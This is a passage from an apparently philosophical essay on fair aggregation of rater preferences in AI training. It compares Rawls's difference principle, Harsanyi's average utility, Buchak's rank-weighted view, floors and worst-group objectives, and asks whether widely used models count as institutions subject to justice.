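| Difference principle | Basic structures that already secure equal liberties and fair opportunity | The prospects of the least advantaged class | By primary goods over a lifetime |

Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others. A person who follows the maximin rule when buying insurance has taken no position on justice. Gibson (2021), in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, emphasises that Rawls meant maximin as a decision rule and never as a principle of distribution. Rawls thought it a poor rule in most situations, and defended it in the original position because of the special conditions there.

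According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls used the maximin argument mainly for the equal basic liberties and a guaranteed social minimum. The parties could also choose a mixed principle that protects the liberties, fair opportunity and a social minimum, and then maximises average utility. The worst outcome under this principle is tolerable, as it is under the difference principle, so maximin is not a rational rule for choosing between them. Rawls therefore needed other arguments for the difference principle.

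Gibson finds the main argument for the difference principle in Rawls's idea of reciprocity. Nobody could have a satisfactory life without the cooperation of others, so everyone has some claim on what people produce together. Suppose that an equal division would give each of two classes 4 units of primary goods. Higher pay for some jobs increases production and gives the more advantaged class 8 and the less advantaged class 5. Still higher pay gives them 12 and 4.5. The difference principle selects 8 and 5. The less advantaged can accept this inequality because they get more than they would under equal division. The more advantaged can't reasonably demand 12, because they depend on the willing cooperation of the less advantaged, who would then get less than 5.

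This argument does not transfer easily to P and Q. Group A's 10 points under model P do nothing to produce group B's 2 points. The two groups want different answers, and one model has to serve both. There is some indirect cooperation, since a large group's subscriptions may pay for a model that a small group also uses, and a shared reward model lets the majority's comparisons benefit the minority. But to use Rawls's argument, a developer would have to show how each group contributes to what the others get, and group rewards contain no information about this.

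Rawls is partly responsible for the confusion because, as Shenoy and Martin observe, he usually presented the difference principle as a maximin principle. If each class's share of primary goods is represented by a number, the principle does require maximising the smallest number. But Shenoy and Martin also stress that it applies only to choices among arrangements that already secure equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity. The worst-group objective has no such requirement. If a model restricted what some users could say about politics and the lowest group reward rose as a result, the change would count as an improvement under that objective.

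### The lowest reward can belong to the rich

A group may have a low reward because its members have high standards. Suppose wealthy investors want long, heavily sourced analysis and mark most answers down, while people claiming welfare benefits want plain instructions and are easy to please. Under model R, the investors' reward is 3 and the claimants' is 8. Under model S, the rewards are 4 and 5. The worst-group objective selects S, although each claimant loses 3 points and each investor gains only 1. Under the difference principle, the claimants are the least advantaged group whichever model is chosen, because they have less income and fewer opportunities.

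This problem appears in the technical papers' results. After Srewa and colleagues trained a model with their method, men had the lowest score of the eight US demographic groups they plotted, below people who had not finished high school. The scores measured how closely the model matched each group's survey answers, which has no obvious connection with social disadvantage.

*SharedRep-RLHF* includes a lemma that the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal model would spread its answers most widely. This is roughly the group with the least definite preferences, and there is no reason to expect it to be poor or badly treated. The lemma also can't hold for every way of scaling the rewards, because adding 10 to all of one group's scores could change which group is lowest without changing any group's ideal model.

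A developer can avoid rewarding groups for having high standards by comparing each group's score with the highest score the developer could have achieved for that group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) calls the ratio between the two the group's distortion. If investors would score no model above 4 and the developer gives them a model they score 4, their distortion is 1 and they have no grounds for complaint, however low the score looks.

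Brodkey and colleagues also let the model treat groups differently, based on information from users' accounts. They tested this with people's ratings of four coffees. When everyone faced the same mix of coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.28, meaning that the best fixed mix for that group would have given it 28% more. Letting the mix vary by group reduced this to 1.08. Investors and claimants could also each get the kind of answer they want, so the developer would not have to choose between R and S. The conflict would remain for decisions that must be the same for everyone.

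### Breaking ties: the lexical version

The maximin formula gives the same score to an option where two groups get 5 and 8 points and one where they get 5 and 10, although the second is better for one group and worse for neither. *Pessimistic Evaluation* points out that the formula therefore violates the Pareto principle, and credits Sen with the usual fix, leximin. Leximin compares the worst-off first and, if they are equally well off under both options, compares the second worst-off, and so on up. Gibson gives the example of three people who could have 6, 6 and 2 or 55, 5 and 2. The lowest figure is 2 in both cases, so leximin compares the next lowest, 6 and 5, and ranks the first option higher.

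Rawls stated a lexical difference principle of the same form for cases where changes among the better-off make no difference to the least advantaged. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that Rawls had given two incompatible reasons for the difference principle. One is that inequality is unfair unless it helps the people at the bottom, which would make it unjust to raise the better-off from 8 to 10 while the worse-off stay at 5. The other is that nobody should block a gain that leaves no one else worse off, which would allow the change. Gibson replies that the principle sets fair terms for cooperation and does not need to determine whether every such change is just.

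Leximin would change little in preference training. Two estimated group rewards are almost never exactly equal, so a developer would rarely consider any group but the lowest. Leximin also keeps the most questionable feature of the worst-group objective, which is that a gain of 0.01 for the lowest group outweighs a loss of several points for everyone else, even when 0.01 is far smaller than the error in the estimate.

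### What a difference principle for AI would measure

*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) suggests building egalitarian welfare functions into reward modelling, and lists performance, fair representation and helpfulness as things a language model might distribute among groups. None of these is a primary good, but each can affect one. For example, a model that explains an eviction notice clearly may protect a tenant's income and home, and a model that treats a dialect as a mistake may damage the social bases of self-respect for the people who speak it.

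Someone applying the difference principle would therefore identify the least advantaged by income, opportunities and the other primary goods. They would reject any arrangement for AI that infringed equal liberties or fair opportunity, then estimate how each remaining arrangement would change the lifetime prospects of the least advantaged. The price of access and the effect of AI on wages could each matter more than the tone of the answers. A higher group reward might be weak evidence that a model helps a disadvantaged group, provided its members can tell which answers are good for them, but it could not replace the other measurements.

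### Defending the worst-group objective without Rawls

One could defend the worst-group objective by arguing that one person's gain never makes up for another's loss. Gibson discusses a theory by the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö that gives absolute priority to the worst-off person for this reason, and argues that it differs from Rawls's. Tännsjö's theory does not quite support the worst-group objective either. A reward model fitted to a whole group blends its members' preferences, so a gain for most of the group can hide a loss for a few. Someone who rejects offsetting one person's loss with another's gain should reject it within groups too, and look for the worst-off individual. Developers seldom have enough comparisons from any one rater to do that.

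The complaint about permanent minorities is more persuasive. If the same people lose every disagreement, it seems right to give them more weight than their numbers alone would. But the worst-group objective would choose Q to benefit even one person in a thousand, although the other 999 would lose 2,997 points in total. It is hard to believe that fairness requires this when the disagreement is about the length of an answer.

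The best defence, in my view, does not depend on egalitarian principles at all.

 It concerns developers who do not know who will use the model. Whatever the groups' shares turn out to be, the average reward cannot fall below the lowest group reward, and it falls that far only if every user belongs to the lowest group. In symbols, with s for group B's unknown share,

lowest group reward = the minimum, over every s from 0 to 1, of (1 − s) × A's reward + s × B's reward.

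Maximising the lowest group reward therefore maximises the average that the developer can guarantee. Model Q's average can't fall below 6, whereas model P's could fall to 2. If group B turned out to be 60% of users, Q would average 6.4 and P 5.2. A developer who reasons this way is applying the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty to the unknown mix of users. They can still agree with Harsanyi that the average is what matters.

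The defence weakens as the developer learns more about the users. If the developer knows that group B makes up between 10% and 30% of them, P averages between 7.6 and 9.2 while Q averages less than 7, so uncertainty about the mix is no reason to choose Q.

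## Rules between the average and the worst case

A developer who knows that group B makes up 20% of users may still hesitate to release model P, which leaves that group with 2 points. They may also not want to ignore group A's points, as the worst-group objective would. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Lara Buchak argues that the original position supports a rule between the average and worst-group objectives.

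### Weighting outcomes by rank

Buchak takes two assumptions from Harsanyi without arguing for them: the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone, and everyone's utility is on one scale. She changes the rule for choosing under risk. In expected utility theory, an 80% chance of a gain counts for exactly 80% of the gain. Buchak thinks a rational person may count it for less, because they care more about how things go if they are unlucky. A risk function, r, gives the weight that a person puts on a gain they have a chance p of receiving. It runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls as p rises. With two possible outcomes, the value of an option is

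worst + r(p) × (best − worst),

where p is the chance of the better outcome. Someone who does not know which group they will be in has an 80% chance of being in group A, which does better than group B under both models.

| Risk function | r(0.8) | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p (expected utility) | 0.8 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| r(p) = p² | 0.64 | 7.12 | 6.64 |
| r(p) = p³ | 0.512 | 6.10 | 6.51 |
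| r(p) = 0 unless p = 1 (maximin) | 0 | 2 | 6 |

A moderately cautious chooser, with r(p) equal to p squared, takes P, and a more cautious one, with p cubed, takes Q. The formula in effect gives group B, which is only 20% of the population, a weight of 1 − r(0.8). This is 36% for the first chooser and 49% for the second. The choice switches to Q when the weight passes three-sevenths (43%), which is also where the average objective switches.

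The formula adds one step for each extra outcome. Buchak's example is a job at a start-up, with a 20% chance of utility 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly better than a dull job worth 4 for certain. Someone with r(p) = p² starts from the guaranteed 1 and adds 0.64 × 3 for the 80% chance of at least 4, 0.09 × 2 for the 30% chance of at least 6, and 0.0001 × 1 for the 1% chance of 7. The total is 3.10, so they keep the dull job.

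If we replace chances with shares of a population, the same formula ranks societies. Buchak calls this view relative prioritarianism. It gives people extra weight according to how they rank in well-being within their society, whereas ordinary prioritarianism does so according to how badly off they are in absolute terms.

### Choosing for a stranger

People differ in how much risk they will accept, so Buchak needs to say which risk function the chooser should use. Suppose an acquaintance's shoulder hurts, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would slightly help a pulled muscle and do nothing for a spasm. You might reasonably try heat on your own shoulder, but Buchak thinks you should give the acquaintance ice unless you know they would take the risk.

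Buchak generalizes this into the principle that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She treats tastes differently. If most people prefer chocolate ice cream, that is a reason to buy chocolate for someone else. But if most people would risk the heat and a sizable minority would not, she thinks the majority's view is not a strong enough reason to risk it for a stranger.

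Buchak stops short of maximin because people who end up well off can also complain that they could have done better. A weaker justification can answer their complaints, but they are still owed one. She thinks the better-off could fairly easily accept losing 20 units so that the worse-off gain 10, but perhaps not losing 2,000 for the same gain. From P to Q, each member of group A loses 3 points and each member of group B gains 4, so neither group's complaint is trivial.

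The argument would also explain why people can be more cautious about others' health than their own. Buchak cites a 1993 study by Eric Nord in which people judging health programmes gave the worst-off about five times as much weight as the best-off, although most were much less cautious about their own health. On her view this is consistent, because people may choose their own risks but must be cautious with other people's.

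### Does a chooser know the size of each group?

Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues against the equiprobability assumption. To weigh every position by its share of the population, the parties would have to know which social classes each principle of justice would produce and how large each class would be. For example, a society that maximised average utility would need to pay people enough to fill its necessary jobs, and that pay would depend on how people value leisure and even on how much they envy one another. Weithman doubts that anyone could work this out in advance.

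In a later article, Buchak imagines discovering that a certain arrangement always puts 60% of people in the upper class. Knowing this would not help anyone favour themselves, so she sees no reason to hide it behind the veil. Weithman replies that the veil does more than secure impartiality. The size of each class depends on a society's technology, culture and balance of power in the labour market, some of which may be unjust. If people chose principles in light of those facts, they would be taking the facts for granted and could not use the principles to criticise them.

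Weithman limits this objection to the basic structure and allows that Buchak's approach may suit narrower questions, such as how to distribute scarce medical resources. Training a model looks like one of these, and a developer can count users. Still, both parts of the objection apply on a small scale. If half of group B left because model P served them badly, the group's share of users would fall from 20% to about 11%, and P's average would rise from 8.4 to about 9.1. Group B's share may also be only 20% to begin with because earlier models served it badly. A developer can avoid the first problem by fixing the shares before choosing a model, but can avoid the second only by deciding whom the model is meant for.

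Rejecting the assumption of equal chances would not by itself justify maximin. In *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Gustafsson argues that the parties would reject the difference principle even if they had no probabilities. *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness* replies that Gustafsson's cases assume that what is rational for an individual is also rational for a group choosing together.

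### When the outcomes are uncertain too

Buchak considers only societies in which each position has a known outcome. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that when outcomes are uncertain, Buchak's use of the veil recommends some choices that rational individuals unanimously oppose, and some that are certain to produce a worse distribution by her own standard.

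An invented example shows how the second problem can arise. Ann and Bob will use one of two models, T or U, and next year's questions are equally likely to be hard or easy.

| | Hard questions: Ann, Bob | Easy questions: Ann, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Model T | 2, 2 | 10, 10 |
| Model U | 4, 1 | 9.9, 9.9 |

With r(p) = p², T has the better distribution whether the questions are hard (2 to 1.75) or easy (10 to 9.9). But someone behind the veil doesn't know whether they will be Ann or Bob or which questions will come up, so they face four equally likely outcomes. Applying the same formula to all four gives T a value of 4 and U a value of 4.16, so they would choose U, although T is certain to give the better distribution. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use Buchak's rule in training, because every model has uncertain outputs.

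In *Original position arguments*, De Coninck and Van De Putte give a general result about which rules the veil can support. In their model, a society chooses between options without knowing the state of the world or how likely each state is. Behind the veil, the chooser also doesn't know who they are, so each option has one possible outcome for every pairing of a state with a person. De Coninck and Van De Putte then apply ordinary rules for individual choice to these outcomes. Maximin leads to maximising the lowest outcome that anyone gets in any state. Treating all the pairings as equally likely and maximising expected utility leads to maximising the average outcome across all the pairings.

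They prove that an argument of this form can support a social rule if and only if the rule ignores two kinds of swap, each made the same way for every option. The first swaps people's outcomes within a state, such as giving Ann's to Bob and Bob's to Ann. The second swaps one person's outcomes between states.

The worst-group objective fails this test if we treat each output as an outcome. It averages each group's reward over the model's possible outputs and then takes the lowest average, and De Coninck and Van De Putte prove that no original position argument in their framework can support a rule of this form. In the earlier example of two equal groups that want answers y and z, someone who doesn't know which group they belong to has a 50% chance of a good answer whether the model always gives y or picks between y and z at random. They have no reason to prefer either model, but the worst-group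 objective ranks the random one higher.

One answer is to treat a user's whole experience as the outcome, as in the earlier reply to Diamond, and maximin would then favour the random model. De Coninck and Van De Putte suggest instead keeping uncertainty about who one is separate from uncertainty about the world. This would let a defender of Buchak's rule rank each state's distribution first and then average over states, which picks T over U.

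### The average with a floor

A simpler compromise is to maximise the average among the options that leave everyone above some minimum. The mixed principle described earlier, which Rawls called restricted utility, does this, and groups in laboratory experiments have often chosen a rule of this kind. A minimum of 3 excludes model P, whose lowest group reward is 2, and leaves Q. A minimum of 1 excludes neither, so the developer releases P for its higher average. A minimum of 7 excludes both.

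In reward training, a developer could write the floor, c, as a constraint:

maximise 0.8 × A's reward + 0.2 × B's reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model),

subject to A's reward ≥ c and B's reward ≥ c.

A standard way to solve such problems is to give each group an extra weight that starts at zero. After each round of training, the developer raises the extra weight of any group below the floor and lowers that of any group above it, though never below zero. When training settles, only groups that would otherwise fall below the floor still have extra weight.

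Setting a floor can lower the average much less than choosing Q outright. Ignoring the penalty for drift, suppose the developer can release a mixture that behaves like P in some conversations and like Q in the others. To meet a floor of 3, the mixture needs to behave like Q only a quarter of the time. Group B then gets 3 points and group A gets 9.25, for an average of 8.0, compared with 6.8 under Q. Each further point on the floor lowers the average by 0.4, so the developer can weigh that loss before choosing a higher floor.

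Rawls objected that restricted utility does not settle where the minimum should be. He suspected that people who set it by intuition might be relying on the difference principle without realising it.

### Machine-learning objectives with a dial

Researchers have built similar compromises into methods for training predictive systems, though not with raters in mind. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* proposes minimising

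(1/λ) × log(the average of e^(λ × loss) over everyone in the data),

where a person's loss measures how badly the system predicts their case. As λ approaches zero this becomes the average loss, and as λ grows it approaches the largest individual loss. The paper presents the formula as a relaxed veil of ignorance. The chooser is equally likely to be anyone in the data, knows what counts as a loss, and dislikes risk to a degree set by λ.

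If we treat the scores of P and Q as negative losses, P wins when λ is below about 0.24 and Q wins above it. This threshold depends on the units, so doubling every score would halve it but would not change the ranking under Buchak's formula. The paper also acknowledges that its chooser still maximises expected utility, with a utility that falls faster as losses grow. Its rule is therefore closer to Harsanyi's with a cautious chooser than to a midpoint between Harsanyi and Rawls.

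In its experiments, raising λ reduced the largest individual loss but increased the average loss on two of five datasets, and made almost no difference on a dataset of credit-card defaults. On a set of arrest records from Florida, raising λ made the losses of racial groups more equal, but partly by increasing both the average and the highest group loss. A developer who moves toward the worst case for individuals may therefore not help the worst-off group.

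Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, imagines the veil as a game. One player designs a world, and an opponent then decides whom the designer will be in it. An opponent with a free choice always picks the worst-off person, so the designer maximises the minimum. If the opponent has to draw the person at random using the true population shares, the designer maximises the average. Cousins then lets the opponent change the shares, but requires each group to keep at least a fraction γ of its true share. The designer's best plan is to maximise

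γ × average + (1 − γ) × minimum.

P wins if γ is above five-sevenths, and Q wins if it is below. If the opponent instead chooses how to assign a fixed list of weights to the groups, the result is a rank-weighted rule like Buchak's.

### Can anything about raters set the dial?

*From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* leaves λ to the designer's preferences. Buchak's more principled answer is to use the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, but she admits that it is hard to say exactly where reasonable caution ends. The relevant risk for citizens is to their whole life, while for users it may be a badly formatted email or bad advice about a drug, and a reasonable person could be far more cautious about the advice. Nord's ratio of five to one, which came from judgments about illness, would give group B about 56% of the weight and select Q, but it would be strange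 to apply it to the length of an answer.

Raters' comparisons do not show their attitudes to risk, since the comparisons involve no risk. Even if a developer asked users which risks they would take, Buchak would not use their typical attitude to decide how to treat the worse-off. She also notes that people tend to give too much weight to small chances of both very good and very bad outcomes, so a rule based on typical attitudes would, oddly, favour the best-off group as well as the worst-off.

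A floor is easier to justify for citizens, who need a certain amount of food, shelter and income, than for reward scores, because a score of 3 does not correspond to any need. A developer could instead require that no group do worse than it did under the previous model. This avoids having to say what a score of 3 means, but it protects a group very little if the previous model already served it badly. A better floor might replace reward scores with limits on how often the model misunderstands a dialect, for example, or gives any group dangerous medical advice.

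A developer can use Cousins's game to choose γ from evidence if the game represents uncertainty about the mix of users, as in the earlier defence of the worst-group objective. With γ at five-sevenths, the opponent can raise group B's share from 20% to at most three-sevenths. A developer who is confident that the share will stay below 30% should set γ at seven-eighths, which selects P.

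## The view that the veil suits rules for a shared model, not single answers

Defenders of the average, the minimum and the rules between them use the veil to choose a formula for ranking models by group rewards. Some philosophers would instead use it to choose more general principles for a widely shared model to follow. Others would keep it out of AI training altogether, because Rawls devised it for a society's institutions and a model is a product that people can choose not to use. The dispute is mostly about how closely a widely used model resembles an institution.

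### Principles first, answers later

In Rawls's theory, particular cases are decided only after the veil is lifted. *A Theory of Justice* describes four stages. The parties choose principles of justice, delegates write a constitution that fits them, legislators pass laws under the constitution, and judges and officials apply the laws. People know more at each stage. The delegates know their society's resources and political culture but not their own place in it, while a judge can know every relevant fact about a case.

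AI training could follow a similar order. People behind the veil would choose principles for a shared model, the developer would turn them into detailed guidance, and raters would judge whether particular outputs comply. In constitutional AI, a model already criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. *Justice After Identity* (2026) asks whether such a list should reflect average opinion, expert opinion or democratic agreement, or should protect basic rights or the people most at risk. The average objective is closest to following average opinion, and the worst-group objective is closest to protecting the people most at risk.

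Choosing a rule can give a different result from choosing an answer. Suppose a tenant asks a model how to delay an eviction. Someone who did not know whether they would be the tenant or the landlord might want the model to take the tenant's side, since losing a home is usually worse than losing some rent. But the landlord may ask the same model how to speed up the eviction. People choosing a rule for all such conversations might prefer a model that explains the law accurately to whoever asks, and rely on housing law to protect tenants. They could also know the rule in advance and object to it, which is hard when each prompt is judged separately.

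Some philosophers have applied Rawls's reasoning to single decisions. Derek Leben defended a Rawlsian answer to how a driverless car should distribute risk when it cannot avoid endangering someone. Geoff Keeling argued that there is reason to reject Leben's answer (PhilPeople, *Geoff Keeling*).

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, asked which principles people would choose for AI if they did not know who they were or what they believed. They would probably want AI to be safe, and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they might want humans to keep some control and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of this last principle would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the world's worst-off people. Gabriel also expects people to choose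 different principles for a personal assistant, a commercial service and a system that works in schools or hospitals.

If groups A and B disagree only about the length of answers, none of these principles determines whether a developer should release P or Q. That may be an advantage, since constitutions also leave most decisions to ordinary legislation. Principles for AI could likewise leave developers to settle minor disagreements by averaging.

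*A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) relies less on any particular thought experiment. It rejects two common aims for AI: following people's intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. It argues that both give too little guidance when a model's actions affect several people, and that neither comes with a justification that people with different values could accept. Gabriel and Keeling propose that a model should follow principles that come from a fair process. This could presumably be a real process, such as a citizens' assembly, so someone could accept their proposal without using the veil.

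### Can a model be part of the basic structure?

Rawls started with the basic structure because it profoundly affects people's prospects from birth and shapes what they want and who they become. People are born into their society, and few have a real chance to leave. He also started there because many trades could each be fair and still leave some people so poor that they must accept whatever terms the rich offer. He called the conditions that prevent this "background justice" and thought that only institutions, such as a system of taxation, could maintain them.

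Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some AI systems now affect both background justice and people's life chances. Courts use algorithms to help decide who gets bail, governments to decide who gets welfare or public housing, and lenders to decide who gets a loan. These decisions are based on people's past and affect what they can do next. On credit scores, Gabriel quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's point that when a lender labels someone a risk and charges them more, they become more likely to default.

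Most of these examples are systems that score people, not language models trained on raters' comparisons. But a language model could also be used to score people. The table compares three hypothetical uses.

| | Assessing benefit claims | Tutoring every pupil in state schools | Helping an adult write emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profound effects | Can decide whether a family has an income | Can affect what pupils learn and aim for | Usually saves or wastes a few minutes |
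| Present from the start | Can affect a claimant's children from birth | Begins in the first years of school | Begins in adulthood |
| Hard to escape | Claimants cannot choose another agency | Few families can change schools over it | The user can choose another assistant |

One model could serve all three uses. Gabriel holds that an algorithm's moral properties depend on the social system around it, not just on the model. If so, principles of justice apply to each use, and we can't infer them from the model's training objective.

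For AI in major institutions, Gabriel thinks "the appropriate goal of AI alignment is not an open question" because Rawls's principles already supply it. An agency that wanted to use a model to assess benefit claims would have to give reasons the public could accept, test the model beforehand and explain its performance in plain language. It would also have to apply its rules evenly and perhaps respect a new basic right to privacy. Fair equality of opportunity would require it to counteract disadvantages of race or class, and ignoring race and class may not achieve this.

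The difference principle would require the agency to compare the model with other possible designs. A model that left the poorest claimants better off than before would still fail if another design would help them more. Gabriel also argues that a government cannot always fix a bad design later by redistributing money, partly because the money may not restore people's self-respect.

Gabriel is less certain about AI outside major institutions. Search and recommendation systems influence what people believe and want, so their effects may well be profound, but it is unclear whether those effects matter for background justice. Gabriel therefore calls attempts to extend the principles to such systems somewhat inconclusive.

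Even if such systems are outside the basic structure, justice can still limit them. Rawls did not count the media as part of the basic structure, but he thought society should organise it so that citizens keep a fair chance of political influence. Gabriel also cites the technology theorist Langdon Winner's argument that people have a right to be consulted about any technology with a large enough impact.

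A system that makes enough individual decisions may also function as a set of rules. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* compares AI with traffic law. Police can enforce speed limits but cannot control every movement of every vehicle, whereas AI practically could. If a public authority used AI this way, the system's separate decisions would together function much like a law. The article argues that such control is justifiable only if everyone affected has good reason to accept the system's outputs.

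### The case for leaving training to developers

Lechterman, in *AI Governance and the Institutional Division of Labor*, describes a more traditional position. In this view, the basic structure consists of the background rules for social and economic life, so a technology cannot itself be part of it. Justice applies to AI only indirectly, when institutions regulate or adopt it. A developer has no duty of justice to make its models promote equality or to ask the public how to train them. A company that tried might even be taking over decisions that belong to the public. Lechterman also gives the opposing argument that a narrow view of the basic structure may leave society without an adequate response to the injustices AI can cause.

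Rawls applied his principles of justice to the laws governing churches, universities and firms, not directly to their internal decisions. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), he wrote that a church need not choose its leaders democratically or distribute its offices by the difference principle. But the principles do require that the law not treat heresy as a crime and that members be free to leave. Similarly, the difference principle applies to the tax and property laws that all firms must follow, not to what a firm pays each employee.

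A developer may train a model for people who like short answers, just as a publisher may produce a magazine for people who like fishing. Laws on discrimination, privacy and product safety limit what the developer can do, but they do not determine its training objective.

Competition makes this position more attractive. If one company releases P, another can release Q to attract group B. Group A then gets 10 points from P and group B gets 6 from Q. The average is 9.2, compared with 8.4 when everyone uses P, and the lowest group reward is 6, the same as when everyone uses Q. Two competing models do at least as well as either shared model on both objectives. But this works only if group B is large enough for a company to want its business and its members can find the model that suits them.

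A developer also has no police or courts to make people use its model. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* reports that scholars disagree about how much this matters. Some include only legally coercive institutions in the basic structure, which excludes private companies, while others include any institution with profound enough effects. Scholars who require coercion could still include a public agency that uses a model to stop someone's benefits, but not the company that trained the model.

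A further objection, made in *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022), is that researchers who borrow Rawls's principles for the basic structure of society still lack principles for individual actions. A developer deciding how to train a model acts within existing institutions, many of them unjust, whereas Rawls worked out his principles for an ideal society.

### What developers could use instead

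Someone who rejects the veil still needs a way to judge how developers treat people who disagree. One option is the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, set out in a 1982 essay and then in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Scanlon holds that an action is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People know who they are when they consider the principles, and they compare their objections one at a time without adding them up. In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician at a television station is receiving painful electric shocks, and a rescue would interrupt the broadcast of a football match. Scanlon thinks we should rescue the technician however many people are watching, because no viewer has an objection as strong as the technician's.

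Suppose the strength of a person's objection depended only on how many points they lose. Each member of group B loses 4 points if P is chosen over Q, while each member of group A loses 3 if Q is chosen over P. Group B has the stronger objection, so Q wins whatever the size of the groups.

The worst-group objective also picks Q, but the two approaches can disagree. In the earlier example of investors and people claiming welfare benefits, the worst-group objective picked model S, which gave each investor 1 more point than model R and each claimant 3 fewer. Scanlon's approach would favour R, because a claimant would lose more under S than an investor would lose under R.

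Scanlon did not measure objections in points, though, and probably no one could reasonably reject a principle just because it sometimes led to overlong answers. Someone has to judge which objections are reasonable, and raters' comparisons do not contain that judgment. Levine, Franklin and colleagues propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems approximate the agreements that the people affected would endorse. This might be practical where really negotiating every decision would not be, but users would then have to trust the system's estimate of what they would agree to.

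Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to start from the role a model plays. They argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that raters are usually judging whether an output is good of its kind, for example whether it is helpful or truthful, and not whether they personally like it. Suppose most users would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. By averaging their answers, a developer may learn what would please them, but not whether a good assistant should generate those stories.

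Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant does not assume it knows what a user wants, and leaves hard personal choices to the user. It respects the user's values while letting those values change, and it may refuse to help the user harm others. Everyone with a stake in an AI system would negotiate its standards, which would differ from system to system.

This is a sensible response to many everyday disagreements. A good assistant would learn that one user likes short answers and another likes long ones, so the developer would not have to choose between P and Q. Negotiation is less promising when a standard must apply to everyone, such as a rule on jokes about religious figures, because bargaining power is unequal. A large corporate customer can threaten to leave, while speakers of a minority dialect may have nothing to bargain with. Rawls introduced the veil partly to stop people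 from exploiting such advantages. Negotiators would therefore need a fair way to decide who takes part and what happens if they cannot agree, and the veil could help with that.

People could also vote on the rules. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* suggests that a model's fundamental rules need stronger public endorsement than its lower-level goals, and that voting could provide it. A vote can give rules a legitimacy that an imagined agreement cannot, because people have actually endorsed them. Pooling raters' comparisons doesn't give rules this legitimacy, even though the arithmetic resembles a voting rule, because raters agree only to judge outputs. However, in a vote, a simple majority would choose P over Q if everyone voted for the model that served them better. Someone would also have to decide who can vote, and whether people vote as individuals or through their governments.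 CERTAIN's *New AISoLA contribution on Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* reports that Kevin Baum and Andre Steingrüber find democratic procedures for AI harder to justify than people commonly think, but are also dissatisfied with leaving the decision entirely to experts.

### What the veil cannot decide

Moehler argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (2018) that Rawls and Harsanyi were trying to represent different moral ideals. The original position supports average utility given one ideal and Rawls's principles given the other. Moehler concludes in the abstract that the dispute has no winner (reprinted in Virginia Tech, *Moehler publishes on the Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, 2018). Many commentators, by contrast, treat the dispute as a technical one about rational choice and think Harsanyi was right.

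If this is right, a developer cannot use the veil to avoid a moral choice. Suppose one developer wants each user's satisfaction to count equally, so they tell the imagined chooser that 80% of users belong to group A, and the chooser picks P. Another developer wants terms that each group could accept whatever its size, so they hide the percentages, and a cautious chooser picks Q. Each developer largely determines the answer by deciding what the chooser knows and how the chooser handles risk. To resolve their disagreement, they would have to argue about what they owe to users.

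Experiments have the same limit. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) found that people behind a veil more often favoured the worst-off, but what people choose behind one version of the veil does not show that this version is the right one.

Still, the veil can exclude some bad reasons for favoring a group. Neither Harsanyi's chooser nor Rawls's parties would give a group extra weight because its members resemble the developer's staff or are cheaper to hire as raters.

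### Which facts about use matter

Whether a model is like an institution depends more on who chose it than on how many people use it. Someone who picks an assistant can compare it with others, but someone whose employer, school or government picks one may have no say. A model that ten thousand people depend on for their benefits might therefore be more like an institution than one that a hundred million people use for recipes.

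A model's effect on people's prospects also depends on how many institutions use it. Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 20% of sound applicants, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five reject a given sound applicant is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If all five use the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is one in five. No lender has gained power, but applicants whom the model wrongly rejects can no longer get a loan by going elsewhere.

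Competing companies may not provide real alternatives either. If they hire similar raters and train in similar ways, they may all serve the same minority badly. A researcher could test this by having members of group B compare leading models on questions where the two groups disagree. If every model did badly, competition would not be protecting group B, and the case for common rules would be stronger. If one model did well, cost about the same as the others and was easy to switch to, it would be hard to argue that every other developer had a duty of justice to change its training objective.

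## Can rater data show who gains more or who is worse off?

A developer who chooses between P and Q by formula has to compare points in group A with points in group B. The example so far is based on the assumption that a point means the same thing in both groups. Raters' comparisons cannot show whether this is true, and a different assumption can change which model either objective selects.

### What each objective needs

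Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. The giver has to compare how much each friend would gain, but does not need to know which friend is happier overall. The average objective needs the same kind of comparison, called unit comparability. The developer has to weigh group A's loss of 3 points against group B's gain of 4, regardless of how well off each group was before.

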